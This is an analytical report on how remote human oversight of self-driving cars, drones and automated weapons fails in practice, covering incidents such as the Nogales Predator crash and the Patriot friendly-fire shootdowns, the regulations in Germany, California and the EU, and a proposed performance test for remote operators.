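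Neither the recall report nor the press accounts mention remote staff as a cause of any of these incidents. They may still have played a part, since a recall report covers defects in the vehicle. But one would expect them not to have been involved, because Waymo's agents only answer requests, and a car that hasn't recognised a construction zone has nothing to trigger a request.

A request for remote assistance might not have helped in time. At 65 mph, a car travels 145 metres in five seconds, so an exchange that takes "a matter of seconds" could end well beyond the first cones. As part of Waymo's remedy, the updated cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. This gives a remote agent more time to help, but only after the software has detected a possible zone. The company has also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter construction zones.

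### What incident records can't show

Incidents show that a particular failure can happen, and often how. People outside the companies can't use them to work out how often remote staff are wrong, because they don't know how many questions the staff answer. Suppose investigators found 20 wrong answers about school buses. If staff had answered 1,000 such questions, the error rate would be 2 per cent, and Waymo should probably leave the car where it is rather than ask. If they had answered 100,000, the rate would be 0.02 per cent, and removing the staff might make the cars less safe.

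The known errors are also not a fair sample. The bus in Austin had cameras that film cars passing its stop arms, but most junctions and roadworks have no such cameras. A wrong "go" that harms nobody usually leaves no public trace, and a wrong "wait" looks like an ordinary delay. Zoox told Markey that its crash reports to the regulator would show any part played by remote staff, but the Austin incident involved no crash. Of the seven companies, only Motional stated plainly that its remote staff had not contributed to any crash or near miss.

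Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries, than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. These figures cover the software and the remote staff together, so they can't show whether the remote staff improve safety or occasionally reduce it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds that the software has kept changing as the miles accumulated.

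For each answered request, a useful record would include the question, the agent's answer, the answer reviewers judged correct from the recording, how old the picture was when the agent answered, and whether the car acted on the reply. Analysts could then check for rubber-stamping, and see whether errors become more common late in a shift or over a slower link and whether agents do better than the software's best guess.

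The companies already collect much of this data. Waymo logs every interaction and reviews a sample for correctness, Aurora records each session, and May Mobility records its agents' screens. The companies object to publishing the data because competitors would learn from it. That is a fair argument against releasing the number of requests per mile, but a weaker one against releasing the percentage of correct answers to each type of question, which would not reveal how often the cars request help.

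The reviews would have to be large to rule out rare errors. If reviewers checked 300 answers about school buses and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent at the same confidence level, they would need about 3,000 answers with no mistakes.

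## Accident reports and combat use of drones

Accident investigators publish second-by-second accounts of what drone crews saw and did, although they can't provide an error rate for those crews. One account shows how a pilot who was at the controls throughout lost a working aircraft.

### Flying by satellite

The US Air Force flies its Reaper drones mainly over satellite links, with the crew far from the aircraft, as it did with the Predators it has since retired. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, puts the one-way latency of such links at 0.25 to 1 second. A pilot who moves the controls therefore waits 0.5 to 2 seconds to see the result. An aircraft landing at 100 knots covers 26 to 103 metres in that time.

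The delay matters little at high altitude, where an autopilot can hold height, speed and heading. It matters a great deal near the runway, so the Air Force stationed a second crew there to take off and land by hand over a direct radio link, while a crew in the United States flew the aircraft in between. A pilot at one overseas base told U.S. Air Forces Central that the delay was "not optimal for taking off and recovering aircraft".

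Thirtyacre tested delay on a harder task, a simulated dogfight. He scored the positions of 29 fighter pilots from −1, directly in front of the opponent, to 1, directly behind. In fights that began at high speed, a round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the average score by about 0.4. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more, their speed also varied widely. They could still get behind the opponent at the longest delay, but their simulated aircraft could turn much harder than the opponent's.

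The Reaper's autopilot now lands the aircraft while a distant crew supervises over the satellite link. *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW* (O'Shea, 2026) reports that a Nevada squadron flew its last flights teaching manual landing in May 2025 and began flying combat missions by satellite in October. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that the change also allows smaller deployments, with ten maintainers traveling with the aircraft instead of about 55.

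The crew has moved from direct teleoperation to supervisory control. Munguia, in *SLR*, writes that crews "can intervene immediately" if something goes wrong, but their order takes at least a quarter of a second to arrive and is based on a picture at least that old. Flying by hand would bring back the problem the software solved, so the most useful order is probably a single command, such as one to break off the approach. Munguia adds that most Reaper crews had never launched or landed the aircraft, which makes a bad approach harder for them to recognise.

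A drone can also crash when its crew is beside the runway. Air Combat Command's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A crash* describes a $25.8 million Reaper that crashed on take-off in February 2024 with a launch crew flying it.

### What the aircraft does after link loss

A car that loses its link can usually stop, but the National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a Predator B that, in 2006, was programmed to keep flying. It would turn to a preset heading, go to full power and climb for 51 seconds, unless it was already high enough. It would then fly to a point 2.5 nautical miles away and follow a loop of waypoints until the link came back. It could not land by itself, so if the link never returned, it would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route.

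When a drone loses its link, the only human control over it comes from the planning done beforehand. For the border patrol flights in Arizona, a contractor picked the waypoints from a satellite-image website, where some pictures were one to three years old. Neither the contractor nor the agency that owned the aircraft otherwise checked that the route avoided people's homes.

Link loss can also be a symptom of another fault. A Predator crashed in September 2012 shortly after its crew lost the satellite link. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cause of Predator Crash Remains a Mystery* reports that investigators thought a power failure might have come first but could not prove it. Defense Daily's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* reports that another Predator disappeared in 2017 after its crew lost the link and failed to restore it, for what the Air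 Force called "unknown reasons".

### The Nogales crash

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection was patrolling the Mexican border. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from Sierra Vista, Arizona, over a direct radio link, so satellite delay played no part. Beside him a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from a second console. Either console could fly the aircraft, and the same lever did a different job depending on which one was in charge. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) gives the positions:

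| Lever position | On the flying console | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

Camera operators normally left the lever in the middle. When the pilot's console froze, he decided to fly from the other one, and the agent gave up the seat. The checklist told him to match the levers first, with a pilot in each seat. He was in a hurry, did not use the checklist and made the switch alone. The recorded data show what followed:

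- 3:32:57: control passes to the second console, with its lever in the middle position.
- 3:33:01: a warning of engine failure appears.
- 3:33:15: the camera video stops.
- 3:35:03: the console loses all data from the aircraft.
- About 3:50: the aircraft hits a hillside near Nogales.

The system sounded a warning four seconds after the mistake, but nobody in the control station understood it. The tone was the same for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the backup satellite link had dropped out. The second console's main display did not show the engine readings, because a camera operator does not need them. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and thought that this console might have frozen too.

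The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the drone's engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. Instead, he and the technician shut down the ground transmitter so that the drone would begin its lost-link procedure, which he expected to make it climb to 15,000 feet. Without an engine, it glided below the line of sight, out of reach of the ground station's signal. It had also switched off two systems while on battery power: the satellite backup, which the automatic restart needed, and the transponder that told air traffic controllers its height. It came down within 100 yards of a house, and nobody was hurt.

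A lost-link procedure is designed for a working aircraft that has lost contact with its pilot. This aircraft was still in contact and needed a person to move a lever, so cutting the link removed the only remedy. The pilot who prepared the flight had also wrongly entered a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, although the aircraft was patrolling at about 15,000. Even with its engine running, it would have descended out of the airspace that controllers had reserved for it.

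The investigators gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. At the manufacturer's request, Customs and Border Protection had let him fly before the Air Force approved him, but only with an instructor in the room. He had 27 hours on this model, and most of his drone experience was on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever. The investigators also blamed repeated, unexplained freezes. The log listed 16 since December 2005. Before this flight, a technician had cleared the latest one by swapping the two consoles' processor cards, which could have moved the fault to the backup console.

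The design deserves more of the blame than it gets in the finding. In 2004 a Coast Guard crew shut down the engine of a similar aircraft in the same way but managed to restart it. One proposed fix would block the switch whenever the levers are in different positions, which would protect a hurried pilot better than a checklist does.

The Nogales pilot had authority over the aircraft, a working link and a command that would have taken effect, but he didn't know the aircraft's state. Crews who know it can do a lot even without an engine. White (2026) reports in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* that when a damaged wire cut a Reaper's fuel system in the Middle East in 2025, its crew flew it without power for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing.

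### The Patriot incidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The crews worked beside their own radar and launchers, so no long link delayed the radar picture or their commands. These deaths show that time pressure and trust in the machine can lead to fatal errors even without a delayed link.

The Patriot's semi-automatic mode needs an operator's approval for each shot. Its automatic mode gives the operator only a veto.

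A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the computer used very broad criteria, and that the aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure its crew couldn't see. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and launched an interceptor themselves. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. The crew's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they also lacked the wider air picture that might have made them doubt the classification.

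Commanders then looked for a way to recheck targets before firing. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's review, describes the result in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Units kept the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. The computer was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no enemy missile and instead detected a US Navy F/A-18.

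The person who gave the order therefore did not know that it would set off the launch. The officer could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley thought this was unfair and a clear case of hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In the Tornado case, US Central Command found no negligence and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

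Counts of friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot differ. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts two engagements of friendly aircraft out of 11. Ding (2024) counts three incidents in 12 engagements, including one in which a US F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy missile engagements and some 41,000 friendly flights. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in 4,600 for a missile, the crews would see as many false alarms as real attacks. A crew that believed every alarm would then be wrong half the time, even though the computer had classified more than 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly.

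The Army had taught its crews to believe the alarms. Hawley quotes a description of its culture as "trusting the system without question", and says the Army reduced training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Patriot seemed a great success. A general who asked him for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Ding puts more weight on how contractors build military software, with requirements fixed early and little feedback from the people who will use it. Hawley makes the same complaint about development, so the two explanations are compatible.

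After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That prevented further mistakes, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's labels, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

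### Drones that finish the attack alone

Unlike the Patriot crews, the pilots of Ukraine's small attack drones rely on a link that the enemy is trying to cut. They steer by live video, and jamming often breaks the connection just as the drone nears its target. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of these drones fail to reach their targets.

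One answer is onboard guidance for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks it and steers towards it, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The starting figure is lower than Watling and Reynolds' estimate implies, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks, but it is still large.

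Human control then lies in the choice of target and the decision to let the drone go. If the pilot locks on from 500 metres and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, the pilot's judgement has to hold for 20 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk 30 metres. The pilot can judge what the vehicle is, whether it is a lawful target and who is standing near it at lock-on, but that judgement cannot account for an ambulance that then pulls up alongside, a crew that climbs out to surrender, or tracking software that slips to another vehicle in the smoke.

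Horowitz and Scharre's standard already allows for weapons that nobody can recall. By that standard, a pilot who has clearly seen a tank in an empty field and locks on from close range keeps meaningful control even if the link drops. The case for meaningful control weakens as the distance grows, the picture gets worse, or more people move around the target.

A drone that loses sight of its target might fly on, destroy itself or search for the same vehicle. If its software instead chooses any vehicle that looks similar, human control fails because nobody has judged the new target. The pilot selected one object in one place, and a log that records a human lock-on wouldn't show the substitution.

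### The school in Minab

Outdated intelligence can also hide a delay between a person's judgement and a weapon's impact. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so these remain officials' claims.

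The AI is Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

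These statements don't establish who or what failed. Amodei's point about the human could be true even if that person had no real chance to notice the mistake. The rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone looked at this one, because many teams work in parallel and planners choose some targets long before a war. An inquiry would need to establish how old the information was, whether the reviewers could see its age, who received the warnings, and whether Maven proposed the target or only displayed it.

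If the intelligence was out of date, the failure would resemble a frozen video feed, because the reviewer of a target file would see information that looked current and approve an attack on a place that had changed. Someone has to check the information against a newer source, and faster links or longer deliberation would not replace that check. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, such a source may have existed.

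### What the policies say

US policy does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack, since someone can exercise judgement when designing a weapon or deciding where to send it.

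The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which includes a drone that finishes an attack on the vehicle its pilot chose. Since its first version in 2012, the directive has also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets by themselves when communications fail. This is the right rule for the substitution problem, but it sets no limit on how old the operator's selection may be.

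New autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, with some exceptions. One exception covers supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits the Patriot in automatic mode. Hawley's experience suggests that supervision alone is a weak condition. He found that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console satisfied an older requirement for "positive human control", and he concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

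Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that the Patriot and several other systems have selected and engaged targets for decades, while the political debate has treated such weapons as future technology. The group wants systems certified before the military awards a contract, so that officials and Congress can see where they are likely to fail. Certification could have exposed the Patriot's trouble telling aircraft from missiles, which Army tests had already found but the crews' training never covered.

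No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group's draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". In a UN General Assembly committee in November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution urging progress in these talks, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against.

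## What rules require of remote oversight

Regulators can set design requirements, which specify what a company's system must contain, such as a stop button, a licensed operator or a link with less than a set delay. They can also set performance requirements, which specify what the system must achieve, for example that operators catch most wrong proposals over the slowest link the company allows. An inspector can check a stop button in minutes, but its presence doesn't show that anyone would press it in time. A driving licence is evidence of performance at a different job, because the holder passed the test in the driver's seat rather than remotely.

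Most rules on remote oversight are design requirements. The table gives the most specific requirement for each condition in the German and Californian vehicle rules.

| Condition | Requirement | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Picture and command delays total 0.2 seconds or less, or the vehicle slows down | Germany |
| Awareness | A 210-degree forward view for cars, plus sound from around the vehicle | Germany |
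| Time to act | Emergency services reach remote staff within 30 seconds | California |
| Operator load | One vehicle at a time | Germany |
| Link loss | The vehicle detects it and stops by itself | Germany |
| Quality of decisions | Employers regularly check each remote driver | Germany |

The German entries apply to direct teleoperation. None of the entries limits how long a car's own request for help may wait.

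### Germany's delay budget

Germany published its rules for remote driving in the federal gazette as *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). They apply from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030. The remote driver must work in Germany and is legally the vehicle's driver.

The latency limit covers a round trip, which is the time between the camera capturing an image and its full display, plus the time between the console sending a signal and the vehicle's actuators receiving it. The limit doesn't include the time the actuators take to respond, although the steering motor and its software caused most of the delay in Provost and colleagues' research car.

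If the total exceeds 0.2 seconds, the console must calculate and display a lower speed, and the driver must slow to it as soon as traffic safely allows:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the new speed is 40 km/h. The vehicle then travels 2.8 metres during the delay, the same distance as at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the delay is still too long when the vehicle reaches 40 km/h, the console repeats the calculation from there, giving 32 km/h and then about 26. The vehicle therefore slows only a little during a brief fault but comes close to a stop if the fault lasts.

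The 0.2-second figure is cautious and rests on thin evidence. In experiments by Neumeier and by Chen and colleagues, steering got clearly worse somewhere between 150 and 300 milliseconds. The ordinance also requires each operating company to commission an independent study of the effects on traffic and the remote driver, and of whether the ordinance's requirements are suitable. The final reports come three years after a vehicle's registration, so none can appear before December 2028.

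The rules on awareness require the console's picture to let the driver clearly classify moving and stationary objects, even in the dark. The console must also continuously verify that the driver is "present and attentive", and the vehicle stops itself if the driver ignores the warnings. The attention check follows the EU standard for drowsiness warnings in cars, so it may catch a driver who has dozed off but not one who is watching the screen and has misunderstood the scene.

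A vehicle that loses its link must reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering others. Brettin and colleagues proposed much the same requirement as a precondition for any remote operation.

The ordinance requires employers to check regularly that remote drivers can do the job safely, by accompanying or recording drives or by using a simulator, and bars them from using anyone who fails. This is the closest the ordinance comes to a performance requirement for people. But the provision does not specify hazards, link quality or a pass mark, so a company could run its checks over a perfect connection.

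The German insurers' association, GDV, criticised the draft for being too general about console design. It warned that the remote driver could end up responsible for the consequences of a bad interface, a form of Elish's "moral crumple zone".

### People who advise or approve

A separate German law from 2021 covers self-driving vehicles. Its remote "technical supervisor" may approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes only if the vehicle's data allow the supervisor to judge the situation. This is close to the requirement that an operator have relevant information, although the law leaves it to the supervisor to notice when the data aren't good enough.

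California approved new rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The last public draft of the part on remote staff (California DMV, 2026) sets no latency limit for remote drivers or remote assistants. Companies must train and certify assistants for each type of request and describe how they decide how many assistants they need on duty. Applicants for driverless testing must describe their backup for a lost or degraded link and say how many staff would respond to a stopped vehicle, and how quickly.

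These rules require companies to describe a plan, so a company could have met them before the San Francisco power cut and still have had cars waiting in junctions. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) extends the requirements for remote staff to commercial services. It also requires companies applying to run driverless services to report vehicles that became immobilised in the previous year. These reports can reveal some cases where remote staff answered late, but not cases where they gave a wrong answer.

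California DMV had planned to issue each remote assistant an individual permit, which SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, supported. The DMV dropped the permit, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, after comments that assistants don't perform the driving task, and because staff turnover would make permits a burden. Remote drivers still need a permit. The decision relies on the distinction between advice and driving that Koopman disputes and the Austin school bus case weakens.

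French law regulates even the approval of a manoeuvre that an automated system proposes. France's 2021 decree on automated transport defines remote intervention to include the power to "acknowledge maneuvers proposed by the system", and only an authorised person with a licence for that category of vehicle may do this. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding paper, says that the system remains responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre. It adds that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, its safety demonstration must cover that intervention.

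The same paper summarises EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The remote operator may not drive, and the vehicle needs cameras that let the operator "assess the situation inside and outside of the vehicle". A recorder must store the vehicle's requests and the operator's inputs. Approval authorities must check that the manufacturer has analysed loss of connectivity and "errors or misunderstandings of the remote operator". The regulation addresses the quality of the operator's decisions more than the Californian text does, but a manufacturer can analyse errors without measuring how often they happen.

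The United States has no comparable federal standard for remote assistants. On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate companies' remote assistance, citing differences in their latency standards and operators' qualifications. Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a House bill in July. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), the bill aims to stop automated vehicles from getting in the way of emergency crews, only one of the problems Markey raised.

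### The AI Act and ships

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". Overseers must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and to remain aware of automation bias. "Effectively" could be read as requiring overseers to perform well, but the article sets no measure of performance. Knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it, so a training slide could satisfy the awareness requirement without changing how often overseers accept wrong outputs.

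For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. The second check helps little if both people tend to make the same mistakes, as the students in the blood-cell experiment did.

Article 14 doesn't bind carmakers directly. The EU only has to take the article into account when it writes the rules for cars, aircraft and ships' equipment.

The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and to have a mandatory code in force by 2032. Its working group agreed in 2023 that every such ship needs a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene when necessary. A master with a working control panel has the means to intervene even if there is no time to use it. If the rules also required Rødseth and colleagues' comparison of the response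 deadline with the operator's maximum response time, a shipowner would have to prove that the master could respond in time.

### For and against a fixed latency limit

Germany's transport ministry has gone furthest in favour of a numerical limit on delay. Such a limit applies equally to every company, software can check it throughout a trip, and exceeding it triggers an immediate response without any argument about whether the operator was coping.

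*Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024), a consultation paper from Australia's National Transport Commission, proposed that remote operators work from within Australia, because a longer route adds latency and investigators' powers often end at the border. The developer of the driving system would have to ensure safe remote operation "so far as is reasonably practicable", and could set out the connection needed in its safety plan.

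The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers in the United States, opposed a similar Californian proposal to keep remote staff within the state, denying that working from elsewhere would "raise latency or other safety concerns". It was nearly right about latency, since 4,000 kilometres of fibre, at 200 kilometres per millisecond, adds about 40 milliseconds to a round trip, a fifth of Germany's limit. Investigators' powers are a stronger argument than latency for keeping staff in the state, at least when the alternative is staff abroad.

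California's regulator has a broader reason for avoiding fixed standards. It wants each company to present a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe, and to explain which standards it used, and it says it does not intend "to prescribe one specific standard". The regulator was not writing about latency, but the same reasoning applies because the tolerable delay depends on the task. Aurora says its trucks must be safe even if nobody replies, which would make a latency limit unnecessary for them.

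A single delay limit for every task would be arbitrary. Germany's formula partly avoids this problem by tying the limit to speed, which suits remote driving. In remote assistance, the link accounts for a small part of an exchange that takes seconds, and a company could meet a 0.2-second limit while a request waited a minute in a queue. A limit on the age of the picture used for each answer would work better there. The car would reject any answer based on a picture older than the limit, much as May Mobility's system blocks expired commands.

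### A test of the person and the link together

None of these rules requires the following acceptance test, which is an inference from the experiments on delay, takeovers and approvals:

1. The company sets the link to the worst condition in which it still lets staff work, with the longest delay, the most jitter and the poorest video.
2. Its own agents work a full shift at the peak rate of requests, with quiet spells and the usual targets for handling time.
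3. The testers plant wrong proposals among the right ones, using recorded or simulated scenes so that no real vehicle acts on an answer. Some copy known failures, such as the Austin school bus, with the car's original wording. In others the picture is too poor to judge, and the correct response is to hold the vehicle.
4. The testers record what the vehicle would have done, whatever button the agent pressed. If the machine acts unless someone objects, a veto that arrives too late counts as an approval.
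5. They compare the refusal rates for wrong and right proposals, then repeat the test over a good link.

Each step fills a gap in the experiments. Veitch and colleagues had too few participants to test a heavy load, a short time window and missing decision support together, and Hossain and colleagues compared safe and unsafe requests without a delayed link.

Suppose the agents handle 4,000 requests over each link, and 200 of the proposals are wrong. These results are invented:

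| | Good link | Worst permitted link |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals refused | 150 of 200 (75%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Right proposals refused | 76 of 3,800 (2%) | 380 of 3,800 (10%) |
| Difference | 73 points | 35 points |

On the worst link, the agents refuse more of the right proposals and fewer of the wrong ones, so the difference between the two refusal rates falls by half. The company could demand a better link or program its cars to stay stopped when the link is this poor. Repeating the test at several delays would show where the difference begins to shrink, giving an evidence-based latency limit for this job.

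The test is practical for a large fleet. At 30 seconds a request, 4,000 requests take 33 hours, or under two hours each for 20 agents. With 200 wrong proposals, a measured refusal rate of 75 per cent has a margin of error of about six points either way. With only 20 wrong proposals, 15 refusals would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent. The real margins would be somewhat wider, because answers from the same agent tend to be similar.

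The results would probably overstate how well agents catch errors at work. One proposal in 20 is wrong in the test, which is probably a higher rate than they meet at work, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. The agents would also know they were being tested. Unannounced planted cases during ordinary shifts, like those airports use, would show whether they do as well on the job. Companies might also train staff on the test scenes, so the regulator should choose the scenes and change them.

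The regulator would also have to set the pass mark by deciding how many needless stops are worth one avoided collision. It could introduce the test without much new law, since the results could serve as evidence in a Californian safety case or in the EU's analysis of operator errors. The test can't identify the failure in the Phoenix construction zones, where the cars apparently never detected that they needed help.
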